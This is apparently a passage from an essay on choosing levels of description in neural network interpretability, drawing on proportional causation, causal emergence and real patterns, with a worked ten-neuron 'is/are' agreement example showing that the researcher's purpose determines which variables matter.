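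The length of a description also depends on which terms the language already contains. A description that mentions "city names" is short only if nobody has to define that term. Short descriptions can also be hard to read, as a compressed file is much harder to read than the longer text it encodes. Krakauer and colleagues count compressed representations among the signs of emergence when the model itself uses them. An analyst can find an efficient summary of a network's activity without showing that later layers use anything like it.

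### Causes that fit their effects

Philosophers have a related idea about how much detail a cause should include. In an example from Stephen Yablo, a pigeon trained to peck at anything red sees a scarlet triangle and pecks. The triangle's redness is a better candidate for the cause than its specific shade, because the pigeon would also have pecked at a crimson one. Yablo calls a cause proportional to its effect if it includes enough detail to account for the effect and no more. James Woodward similarly argues that a causal explanation should include the differences that change the effect and omit those that don't.

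Hoel's measures of sufficiency and necessity capture part of this idea. Suppose the triangle can be scarlet, crimson, blue or green, equally often. "Scarlet" scores 1 on sufficiency for a peck but only 2/3 on necessity, because crimson, one of the three other colours, also produces a peck. "Red" scores 1 on both measures.

However, the proportional level of detail depends on the effect being explained, even when the facts about the triangle stay the same. If someone wants to know why a photograph of the triangle has a particular shade, "scarlet" is the right level of detail because "red" is too coarse.

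Dewhurst (2020), in *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns*, argues that causal emergence also concerns what is useful to an investigator. Hoel's interventions show which descriptions make the results of interventions easier to predict. According to Dewhurst, this supports a claim about explanation, but not the stronger claim that a macroscale has new causal powers, because any intervention on a macroscale is also an intervention on its microscale. If the macroscale intervention produced extra causal power, there should be a matching change in the microscale intervention, but only the description has changed.

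This argument is especially clear for neural networks, because a researcher can switch a feature on only by changing activations. It also fits the result that a group of neurons and its coarse variable carry the same information when both descriptions cover the same experiment. Dewhurst does allow a stronger conclusion if causation turns out to be only patterns of information.

Dewhurst doesn't conclude that higher levels are arbitrary. The paper uses Daniel Dennett's idea, developed by Don Ross and James Ladyman, that some patterns are real because they allow predictions and describe a system more efficiently than a list of every detail. Whether a pattern shortens the description is a fact about the system, at least once the encoding is fixed. But Dewhurst also cites Holly Andersen's view that people with different goals can divide the world into different real patterns.

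Dewhurst suggests that effective information could give us a formal way to choose among these patterns. That is optimistic, because effective information depends heavily on the weights and the permitted groupings. The more modest claim, that a higher level can be real and useful without adding causal power, doesn't depend on any particular score.

### Two aims for one network

Suppose a model chooses between "is" and "are" by adding up the activations of ten neurons and answering "are" if the total is positive. Each neuron is normally +1 for a plural subject and −1 for a singular one. On prompts such as "The keys to the cabinet", neuron 7 reacts to "cabinet" and drops to −20. The other nine neurons add up to 9, so the total is −11 and the model wrongly answers "is".

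A researcher who wants to predict the model's answers on new inputs should use the total. It is a feature in the usual sense, and it predicts every answer, including the wrong ones. Recording all ten neurons would take more space without improving the predictions.

A researcher who wants to correct the mistake without causing others has to look at the neurons separately. Adding 12 to the total fixes the faulty prompt, but it also raises the total for ordinary singular subjects from −10 to 2, so the model now gets those wrong. Any constant large enough to correct the mistake has this effect. Keeping neuron 7 between −1 and 1 raises the faulty prompt's total to 8 and leaves the totals for ordinary prompts unchanged.

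Both descriptions are correct, and neither makes the other redundant. Once the researcher knows where the fault is, they can predict the effect of the repair from only two numbers: the activation of neuron 7 and the total of the other nine. This does not mean that neurons are the best variables in general. If the reaction to "cabinet" were spread over several neurons, the useful variable might be another direction. The aim determines which differences the description must preserve, but the variables that preserve them depend on the network.

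### Whether purpose makes the choice arbitrary

A choice that depends on purpose can still be right or wrong. Preferring total cholesterol doesn't make it a good variable for heart disease. Similarly, correcting the mistake about the keys by shifting the total will damage the model's other answers, whichever level researchers find most natural.

Fixing the purpose also gives a mathematical reason to expect agreement. Rosas and colleagues prove that for any coarse process *Z*, grouping the fine-grained histories by what they predict about *Z* gives the coarsest grouping that loses no information about *Z*'s future. Two people who want to predict the same *Z* and use the same probabilities should therefore arrive at the same groups. Fixing the purpose meets the demand for agreement better than a score that compares levels without specifying what they are for.

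The agreement has limits. If the purpose is only to predict "is" or "are", the coarsest grouping is a two-state variable that merely restates the behaviour. A researcher who wants to know how the network reaches its answer must also specify which intermediate results or interventions the description should predict. Even then, there may be several ways to express the resulting grouping of states as separate variables. If the researcher accepts approximate predictions, several groupings may be good enough, and the researcher must choose between them by deciding how much accuracy to give up for a simpler description.

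A useful statement of purpose therefore includes the effect to predict, the inputs, the permitted interventions, and the acceptable balance between error and length. Researchers should state these before comparing levels. Otherwise they could start with their favourite level, find a purpose it serves well, and present the match as evidence that the level was right.
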